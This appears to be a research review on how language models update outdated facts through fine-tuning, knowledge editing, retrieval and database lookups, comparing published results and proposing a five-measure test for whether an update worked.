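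The third premise is that no training sentence denies the old answer, for example by stating that Hoibalbali doesn't cure the disease. The models are also never trained on verdicts. If all three premises hold, the update changes the answer the model gives but should do little to change its verdict on the old one.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because a model that reasons before judging a proposed answer could compare it with the new one. The models could clearly recall the new answers, so those that accepted the old ones must have skipped this comparison or believed that both answers could be right. Davidson and colleagues see this as another failure, like the reversal curse, to draw conclusions that the training data support.

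Slow forgetting could also explain this result. Even when the models trained on unrelated sentences, they could verify the invented facts for longer than they could state them. After an update, models might therefore keep their old judgements of what is true because these fade slowly, and more training might eventually remove them.

One could test whether a model treats new answers as evidence against the old ones by training two copies of it for equally long, one on the new answers and the other on unrelated facts. If the first copy stopped accepting the old answers no faster than the second, it would not be treating the new answers as evidence against them. The existing experiments don't allow a clean comparison because the learning rate stayed constant during the update but fell during the unrelated training.

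### When accepting both is a mistake

Accepting both answers may be reasonable in the example that Davidson and colleagues use most. Their sample training sentence calls Hoibalbali "a cure", so there could be others, and a person who read both versions would probably conclude that the disease has two cures. The phrase "the cure" in the test question only weakly suggests that there is just one.

The 150 facts cover many other relations in politics, religion, science and society. Some presumably allow several answers and others only one, but the update results do not separate the two, so it is unclear how many of the old answers the models were wrong to accept.

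A head of government is a clearer case. Suppose a model learns that A is the prime minister of an invented country, and later that B is. The model should accept only B as the current prime minister but still remember that A once held the office, so a good test needs questions about the past as well as the present.

| Question | Right reply | Reply if the model accepts both | Reply if the update erased the old fact |
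|---|---|---|---|
| Is B the prime minister? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is A the prime minister? | No | Yes | No |
| Was A prime minister before B? | Yes | Yes | No |

A model could still pass by saying yes to every "was" question and no to every "is" question that doesn't name B. The test should therefore also ask whether C, a politician who never led the country, was once prime minister.

A low rate of accepting old answers is therefore what a developer wants after a correction, but after a supersession it could mean that the model has forgotten what used to be true.

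### Songs from the wrong week

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same problem in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given position in a given week. Some of the incorrect songs were random songs from the top ten, and others held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

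The models rejected songs from neighbouring weeks less often than random ones. The difference was largest for songs one week off and shrank towards five weeks. In a logistic regression on 14,950 replies per model, songs that had held the same position had lower odds of rejection, by about 42% for GPT 5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash, before adjustment for the distance in weeks.

If a model rejects 80% of random songs from the right week, the regression implies the following rejection rates for songs that held the position in another week.

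| When the wrong song held the position | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks earlier | 74% | 82% |
| 3 weeks earlier | 71% | 78% |
| 1 week earlier | 62% | 67% |
| 1 week later | 67% | 65% |
| 3 weeks later | 75% | 76% |
| 5 weeks later | 83% | 81% |

These figures are a rough guide, since the regression assumes that distance in weeks affects random songs and same-position songs equally.

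Confusion about dates seems to explain most of the pattern better than Davidson and colleagues' interpretation, which is that it is a residual form of the both-accepted state. The correct answer to a question about a particular week in 2010 doesn't change when the next week's chart comes out. Gemini 3 Flash also accepted songs that reached the position a week later about as readily as earlier ones, although a later song can't be an outdated answer. Songs move gradually, so last week's number three may well be this week's number four, which makes it easier to mistake for the right answer than a random song.

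The results for GPT 5.4 fit supersession somewhat better, because it was worse at rejecting songs from earlier weeks than from later ones. But charts usually print each song's position from the previous week alongside the new one, which could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would use facts with a current answer, such as who runs a company, and compare how often a model accepts the previous holder with how often it accepts someone who never held the job.

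### Old answers after knowledge editing

Knowledge editing also shows what happens to old answers, because researchers usually replace facts that the model already knows. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the old answers were harder to remove than in the experiment with invented facts.

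They compared four ways of updating a model: LoRA fine-tuning on the new answers; the editing method MEMIT; F-Learning, which makes the model forget the old answer before it learns the new one; and their own method, CoRSA. With the exact wording used in the update, all four succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. The table shows how a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model did on reworded questions from CounterFact, a dataset that replaces real facts with false ones. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the new and old answers. The last column shows how often old answers came back after the model learned a second set of facts.

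| Method | New answer | Old answer | Neither | Old answers that returned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25.3% | 9.8% | 64.9% | 17.1% |
| MEMIT | 27.0% | 8.6% | 64.5% | 12.7% |
| F-Learning | 28.7% | 7.1% | 64.2% | 10.5% |
| CoRSA | 39.7% | 1.3% | 59.0% | 7.7% |

Most replies contained neither the old answer nor the new one, so a low rate of old answers doesn't mean that an update worked. Davidson and colleagues' models, by contrast, switched cleanly to the new answers, probably because they trained on ten wordings of each new fact and because the old answers were recent inventions with no other support. An edit to a real fact has to compete with everything the model learned about it in pretraining.

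Nguyen and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can keep the old answer's probability high while teaching the new one. They attribute this to the similarity between the answers. An old and a new chief executive, for example, are the same kind of answer to the same question. Although a model has to choose one answer when it generates text, learning the new answer doesn't necessarily make the old one less likely. If the new answer rises from 1% to 40%, the old one can also rise from 20% to 30% as other responses become less likely. The new answer necessarily makes the old one unlikely only when it takes nearly all the probability.

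CoRSA therefore works on the margin between the two answers:

m = log P(new answer) − log P(old answer)

The model prefers the new answer when m is above zero. CoRSA widens the margin by adding direct preference optimisation, with the new answer as the better reply in each pair and the old one as the worse. To protect the margin from later training, it also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique that Watts and colleagues applied to pretraining. After a later change to the weights,

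m afterwards ≥ m before + (slope of m along the change) − (κ/2) × (size of the change)²

where κ is an upper limit on how sharply m curves near the current weights. The old answer can return only if the later change uses up the whole margin, which is harder when the margin is wide and κ is small.

The preference pairs include a signal that the old answer is now the wrong one to give, which Davidson and colleagues' rewritten sentences lacked. But Nguyen and colleagues measured only the answers models produced. Training a model not to *say* "Jeff Bezos" when asked who runs Amazon might not stop it from agreeing when someone else says he does. The method also treats a former answer exactly like one that was never true, so the model can't learn from the pairs that Bezos once had the job.

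### Bringing the original answer back

When an edit succeeds, the original fact often remains in the weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) showed this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* with a mask that sets some of the edited weights to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to make models prefer the original answers again, and tested it on edits not used in training.

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. After masking, three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights preferred it for 68% to 82% of unseen edits made with ROME and 70% to 78% of those made with MEMIT. The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. The mask could hardly have stored the original answers to unseen facts, so those answers must have come from the rest of the model.

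Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts without overwriting them. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so strongly that they no longer retrieve the original answer. As a further check, they applied the mask before editing, and the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

It is not very surprising that much of the original fact remains, since ROME changes only one layer and MEMIT only a few. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so the result may not apply to the models that Davidson and colleagues updated. The mask also shows that diverse edits share a weakness that fine-tuned updates may not have.

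Adding learned vectors to the input can bring back the old answer without changing the edited model's weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) put sixteen such vectors in front of each question. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the top prediction matched the one from before the edit 80% of the time on average. When they used ordinary text tokens instead, which anyone could type into a prompt, the average was 49%.

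The same technique improved recall in unedited models by an average of 54% (relative). Some of its success may therefore come from improving recall in general, as well as from undoing the edit. Either way, the old answer must have been available to the edited model.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports a method that reverses chosen edits, restoring the old answers to those facts while largely preserving the other edits.

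These results make it plausible that a model could still recognise an old answer after it has stopped giving it. They do not establish that it would, because none of these measurements involves having the model judge whether a given answer is correct.

### Do edited models judge the way they answer?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for instance changing the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then checked whether the model gave the new answer and whether it judged a statement of the new fact to be true. They found nearly the opposite of a model that accepts both the old and new answers as true.

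After 2,000 edits with MEMIT on a version of CounterFact, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged it true only 37.3% of the time. The other eight methods had the same problem on this dataset, with the new answer judged true between 27% and 36% of the time. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 96.5% of the time and judged it true 48.8% of the time.

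On CounterFact, the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it rejected most of the new facts it had just learned to state. Most likely, its judgments still relied on the original facts. But the correct answer was "true" for every statement in the test, so a bias towards answering "false" would also lower the score. Liu and colleagues did not ask the model about the old answers. If it accepted them, its judgments had not changed, whereas rejecting them too would suggest a bias towards "false".

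Another test by Liu and colleagues suggests why the verdicts lag behind. They asked an edited Llama model with 8 billion parameters to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the model completed such negated prompts with the new answer 69.4% of the time, contradicting the edited fact. The edit seems to have linked the name to the new answer, "English", largely regardless of the words in between. On another dataset, the figure was only 6.2%, so the failure is less general than Liu and colleagues suggest.

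Training on many varied documents produces more consistent verdicts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 generated documents for each. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers from an imagined world where the claim was true, and they gave reasons for the claim and described its consequences.

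A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. After the update, a probe classified the new answer as true and the original one as false for most claims. The update had therefore affected the old answer too, at least in the model's internal activity.

The amount and variety of text probably explain much of the difference. Davidson and colleagues used ten short sentences per fact, none of which gave a reason to doubt the old answer. The form of the question may matter too. Slocum and colleagues built their statements from multiple-choice questions with the old and new answers as options, so the model could compare the two. If asked about only one answer at a time, the model might have still accepted the old answer more often.

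Even this method failed for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This is the reverse of the updating experiment, where models still endorsed the old answer after they had stopped using it.

Training on false claims might also weaken a model's judgement in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which a probe scored true statements 0.88 higher on average than false ones. Training on documents about false facts reduced this difference to between 0.67 and 0.78. But training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may be enough to cause the drop. The control questions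 in Davidson and colleagues' experiment showed no sign that a general loss of judgement made their models accept both answers.

### Could a model tell which answer is newer?

A model that could tell which of two answers it had learned more recently might use this to reject the older one. *Fresh in memory* suggests that models carry some of the necessary information. Researchers fine-tuned a billion-weight Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence, about historical figures whose names were replaced with meaningless aliases. A probe could then distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even though it had not been trained on those people.

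The signal persisted through further training on all six sets mixed together, which did not require the model to retain the original order. After thirty passes, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could also learn to use the signal. After extra training to identify which of two stages an alias came from, it answered correctly for about 80% of new aliases.

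However, this signal shows when a person appeared in training, while an update usually changes a fact about someone or something the model already knows. In an experiment closer to this case, the researchers included every person in both training stages but asked different questions about them in each. The probe identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

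The names themselves might indicate which answer is newer. If Quilbarine first appears in the update, a model might be able to detect that it was trained on this name more recently than on Hoibalbali. This would help less with real people, since a new prime minister has often been in the news for years. The researchers left the handling of contradictory facts from different training stages to future work, so these experiments don't show whether a model would use this signal to choose between two answers.

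A more basic problem is that training order can differ from the order of events. A developer might train a model on this year's news and then on a digitised archive from 2010, so that the model learns about the former prime minister after the current one. Retraining can also change which facts look recent. When the researchers trained the model again on one of its earlier sets, that set moved to the most recent position in the model's internal activity. Training on a set for longer also made it look more recent.

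Replaying old training text could therefore reinforce an outdated answer after a fact has changed. If the replayed text still names the old prime minister, a model that favours what it was trained on most recently would then prefer the wrong name. Identifying the current answer requires information about when each answer was true, which the model can get only from dates and other clues in the text.

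## What this means for keeping models up to date

A developer can update a model by changing its weights, through further training or by editing particular facts. Developers can also leave the weights alone and supply newer facts while the model answers, as documents in the prompt (retrieval) or from a database that the model queries as it writes. Only a change to the weights can erase a fact, but new text in the prompt can also stop a model from using facts it has already learned, so retrieval needs testing on old facts too.

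### The same events, delivered in different ways

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared training, editing and retrieval on real events from January 2024 to October 2025, such as changes of chief executive. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ended in December 2023. The unrelated questions come from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

| Method | Facts from before 2024 | Single new facts | Unrelated questions |
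|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 46% |
| Editing with ROME | 11% | 3% | 45% |
| Editing with MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 43% |
| Editing with WISE | 47% | 11% | 47% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35% | 71% | 40% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% | 45% |
| Chronos (retrieval with a timeline) | 50% | 92% | 51% |

Editing did worst. After ROME or MEMIT, the model was less accurate about the new events than before the update, and it had lost much of its knowledge of earlier ones. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory, changed almost nothing. Fine-tuning taught the model most of the new facts, but its scores fell 11 points on older facts and 5 on unrelated questions. On questions that needed several dated facts about one subject, such as everyone who was the world's richest person during 2024, the fine-tuned model got only 4% right, compared with 40% for ordinary retrieval.

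Retrieval's 11% on facts from before 2024 is odd, because the weights had not changed and the model still had whatever it knew before. The document store held only events from 2024 onwards, and the model probably answered from the retrieved text. Chronos, which Liu and colleagues designed, avoids this. It first has the model list the dated events it remembers, then puts them on a timeline with the retrieved ones. When they dropped the listing step for GPT-4o, its accuracy on older facts fell from 64% to 6%. All the models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

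### Learning the news without its consequences

*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) introduced the Knowledge Update Playground, which tests whether models can also reason from what they learn. It contains 1,000 invented changes to real companies, people, events and other subjects. In one, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship. Each change comes with five invented news articles, mixed with about 48 real articles on the same subject. Li and Goyal kept only changes where the models had beforehand judged the old fact true and the new one false.

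The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on one pass through the articles, then tested both models with multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for Llama. In every row except the last, the model wrote down what it remembered before answering.

| Method | Picks the new fact over three false ones | Picks the new fact when the old one is also offered | Picks the old fact instead |
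|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22% | 3% | 88% |
| Ordinary training | 42% | 17% | 67% |
| Training with rewritten articles added | 41% | 20% | 66% |
| Memory-conditioned training | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| Retrieval | 93% | 82% | 16% |

Li and Goyal propose memory-conditioned training, which starts each article with a passage the model wrote about the subject, so that the model learns the news together with its earlier knowledge.

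After ordinary training, the model still chose the old fact two-thirds of the time. These old facts came from pretraining, whereas the ones that Davidson and colleagues' models readily replaced were invented. Training loss did not help identify the failures, because it was no higher on the articles for questions the model got wrong than on those for questions it got right.

Li and Goyal then wrote 60 questions that depend on a change without naming its subject, such as which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors. They used only changes that both models had got right in multiple choice, but the trained models' answers reflected the new fact at most 3% of the time and the old fact 78% to 85% of the time. With retrieval, answers reflected the new fact 17% of the time and the old fact 66% of the time, probably because a search about Baillie Gifford may not find an article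 about the festival. Even with the right passages in the prompt, the answers reflected the old fact a quarter of the time.

A more elaborate kind of training works better. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including World Cups and typhoons. They trained models on articles about these events and on pairs of better and worse answers. The worse answers were outdated, made up or needless refusals. After learning 542 facts this way, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with about 63% for methods that put the facts in the prompt. Training helped most with questions about the consequences of events. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better for single facts, because the trained model often got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Training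 combined with ten retrieved facts gave the best overall results. Most of these events add to what a model knows without contradicting it, so the study barely tests whether old answers disappear.

The same researchers also measured how much existing knowledge the model lost. Training on the events alone lowered Llama's score on PopQA trivia from 33.0% to 26.8%, but mixing in an equal amount of general training data limited the drop to 31.1%. The loss was much greater for facts closely related to the new ones. In a separate test with 100 false edits to real facts, a model trained on the edits alone had 10% accuracy on related questions whose answers had not changed. When Zheng and colleagues added examples of unchanged facts, this rose to 52%, close to the 54% of a model trained on neither the edits nor the examples, and the edits worked just as well.

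Even a tiny update can do harm. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B ten new facts. Of 2,732 facts that the model had always answered correctly, it then got 409 wrong every time. It also answered "Alençon" thousands of times. The share of test questions it declined to answer fell from 15% to zero, which is a loss because users will ask about events after its training data end. The learning rate was a hundred times the one Li and Goyal used, so a lower rate would probably have done less damage.

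### Changing a database instead of the weights

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to look up facts while writing. When the model is about to state Paris's population, for example, it produces a special token for "population" followed by the name "Paris". Software then pauses the model, finds the number in a database and inserts it before the model continues. The training loss excludes the inserted values, so training does little to make the model memorise them.

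In a test of updates, each of 400 subjects received all the facts of another subject of the same type. Paris, for instance, might receive London's population and area. With the new database, KARLA's 4-billion-weight model immediately answered 96.1% of 1,072 questions correctly. Models updated through LoRA fine-tuning needed hundreds of training steps to approach an acceptable score. A model of the same size that was given the new facts in its prompt scored 87.3% overall, but only 77.8% on the most popular quarter of subjects, where its own memory is probably strongest. Sometimes it gave the original answer despite the prompt. KARLA's score hardly varied with popularity.

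The model needs more training to look up a new kind of relation, and it falls back on its weights when the database has no answer. Crespin and colleagues also found that models trained to use lookups were worse at predicting plain text, without lookups, than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same material.

A database of changing facts would also need dates, and the model's queries would have to use them. If a developer overwrites the entry for a country's prime minister, the database no longer records who held the office before. If the developer keeps both names, KARLA picks one at random, as it does whenever a query has several answers.

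### Outdated text in the prompt

Document collections usually contain old versions of facts alongside new ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the old version. They gave models short lists of numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. In one condition, the list contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, it contained the newest statement, the outdated one and two unrelated ones.

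That single swap lowered accuracy on 74 questions from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated answer. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a set of 100 questions also fell from 45% to 32% when the retrieved text grew from about 4 statements to about 34, even though it always included the newest statement.

In many pairs, however, the outdated statement was true in the real world and the new one was false. For example, one pair replaced Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may therefore come from the model's own memory.

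On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) is a benchmark built around this reform. Seven small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time when given passages from both before and after it, and 2% to 19% of the time when given only the new passage. Labelling each passage with its date helped by at most four points. Five models that had already learned about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time when given both passages. This fits the idea that training on a change helps a model use retrieved text about it, but these five models also differed from the others in size or developer, which could explain the lower rate.

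Facts that change repeatedly are harder still. In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models read long texts in which the answer to a question changed 4.7 times on average, and answered the question again after each new piece. Gemini 3 Pro was right 66% of the time on artificial stories and 76% on novels. On the artificial stories, its accuracy was 70% for answers that changed rarely and 56% for those that changed often. Some models switched answers too readily, and others kept the old answer too long.

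For questions about the present, a retrieval system should remove outdated statements from the text it supplies to the model, or clearly mark them as outdated. It should keep these statements, with their dates, for questions about the past.

### What benchmarks of changing facts measure

Early work on continual knowledge learning tested whether a model could learn new facts without losing old ones. TemporalWiki (2022) compared successive snapshots of Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvolvingQA to test whether models also replace outdated answers. Models trained with the continual-learning methods of the time struggled to do this, especially with numbers and dates. Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss gradients from changed facts were too small to correct the weights.

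Later benchmarks are much larger. *TiC-LM* (2025) covers web-scale continual pretraining. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, which has 506,035 questions drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. At this scale, both retrieval and fine-tuning combined with merging the weights of several models could do better than the editing methods.

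Benchmarks built on real changes go out of date as newer models train on the same events, so Zheng and colleagues built theirs on invented events set in the 2030s. The drawback is that researchers must teach a model these events before testing it on them.

| Benchmark | Material | Abilities it tests |
|---|---|---|
| EvolvingQA | Changes to Wikipedia | Giving the new answer instead of the outdated one |
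| WikiBigEdit | Changes to Wikidata | Stating new facts, also in other wordings and in combination, without disturbing similar facts |
| Knowledge Update Playground | Invented changes to real subjects | Choosing the new fact over the old one, and drawing consequences |
| Liu and colleagues' benchmark | Real events, 2024–2025 | Stating and combining dated facts, recalling earlier ones, and answering unrelated questions |
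| ParallelEvents | Invented events, 2030–2035 | Stating and combining new facts, and declining unanswerable questions |
| OAKS | Stories and novels in the prompt | Following repeated changes |
| ViAdminShift | Vietnam's 2025 reform | Using the new map without prompting, the old map for earlier dates, and leaving unchanged places alone |

### Models that know about a change but don't mention it

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, most of them recent. At least 20 knew about the reform, in that they usually named the right new province when the question mentioned the reform. But when a plain question gave an old address, 14 of these 20 named the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Most of them gave the new answer again when the question started with "As of" and a recent month, and some did so every time.

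*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports the same pattern in smaller models asked who holds a position. When a model had the newer name available but preferred the older one, putting a date before the question led it to give the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

Some of the old answers about Vietnam may be reasonable. A question that mentions an abolished district could be about the old boundaries, and Claude Opus 5.5 seems to interpret it that way. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's current name instead, Claude nearly always gave the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of names that had also existed before the reform.

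Developers and providers often put the current date in a hidden instruction before the user's question. The templates for Llama 3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse-Glimmer all do this, and Muse-Glimmer's also includes the date when the model's training data end. Without that instruction, Muse-Glimmer's share of new answers fell from 55% to 9%.

For most models, though, a date in the hidden instruction had much less effect. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. A tool for looking up the date helped little without reasoning, because five of six models never called it unless told to. Search may not solve the problem either. Phan and Nguyen cite a study in which search agents had today's date but reverted to the dates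 of the documents they found.

New releases bring newer facts. Of 13 Claude models, the four oldest did not know about the reform and the nine later ones did. But without a hint, only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 named just the new province about half the time, and the other seven did so at most 10% of the time. A published training cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer. Phan and Nguyen also note that cutoff dates are rarely available, and that earlier work found models' knowledge often ends before the stated date.

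### An update test with five measures

Take again the country where B has replaced A as prime minister. A test of whether an update worked should cover five things.

| Measure | Sample question | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| States the new answer | Who is the prime minister? | B |
| Accepts the new answer | Is B the prime minister? | Yes |
| Rejects the old answer as current | Is A the prime minister? | No |
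| Places the old answer in its own time | Who was prime minister before B? | A |
| Keeps unrelated facts | Who leads a country where nothing has changed? | Same as before |

As an invented example, if a model accepts the new answer for 95% of facts but rejects the old one for only 20%, it accepts the old answer for the other 80%. If the two judgements are independent, it accepts both answers for 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of facts and only the new one for 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. Even if they are not independent, the share for which it accepts both must be between 75% and 80%.

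Averages can also make a model look better than it is. If it scores 90% on each of the five measures and the errors are independent, it passes all five for only 59% of facts. Depending on how the errors overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A developer should therefore count the facts that pass every measure, pairing each change with an unrelated fact to test for the fifth.

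The fourth measure is easy to neglect, but some models fail it. Phan and Nguyen began questions with "As of January 2025", a date before the reform. Nine of eleven models correctly gave only the old province at least 88% of the time, but the other two, GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4, did so less than half the time.

The unrelated facts should include close neighbours of the changed ones, since these were damaged most in Zheng and colleagues' test of false edits. Neighbouring facts can also be affected when the weights don't change. Adding a recent date to the question led two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to reassign places unaffected by the reform to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy by about 20 points.

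Running the test before the update and sorting the wrong answers by age also helps. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that were still right when the training data ended from those that were already out of date. Llama 2, with data up to September 2022, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still in office at the cutoff, so the model needed new information. If it had named an earlier governor, it might already have learned the newer fact, and a date in the question might have been enough to elicit it.

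### When a model can filter its own answers

A developer could have the model check each answer before giving it, and discard those it rejects. How well this works against outdated answers depends on how much more readily the model accepts new answers than old ones:

odds of new against old after filtering = odds before × (share of new answers accepted / share of old answers accepted)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are new, 30% are outdated and 10% are wrong in some other way. When the model checks these answers, it accepts 95% of the new ones, 80% of the outdated ones and 10% of the rest. Of every 100 answers, 82 pass the check: 57 new, 24 outdated and 1 otherwise wrong. The check removes 9 of the 10 other errors, but 29% of the remaining answers are outdated, almost the same share as before. If the model accepted only 10% of the outdated answers, 61 answers would pass and 93% of them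 would be new.

Filtering is therefore most useful for facts that have not changed, provided the model can recognise its own errors. Song and colleagues' trivia results cast doubt on whether it can. After an update, a model that accepts both the old and the new answer will let most outdated answers through. A filter also can't supply an answer that the model never gives. Most of the models that had learned about Vietnam's reform rarely gave the new province unprompted, so a strict filter would mostly have left them without an answer.

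Showing the model both answers and asking which is current may work better. Phan and Nguyen report that models tested on an earlier benchmark, evolveQA, often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering freely. But Li and Goyal found that models that had learned a change from a few articles usually picked the old fact even when the new one was beside it. Developers also can't easily tell which questions need the extra check. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, automatic methods for detecting a conflict between an old and a new fact scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For facts that are likely to change, checking the answer against a dated source is safer than relying on the model's choice.
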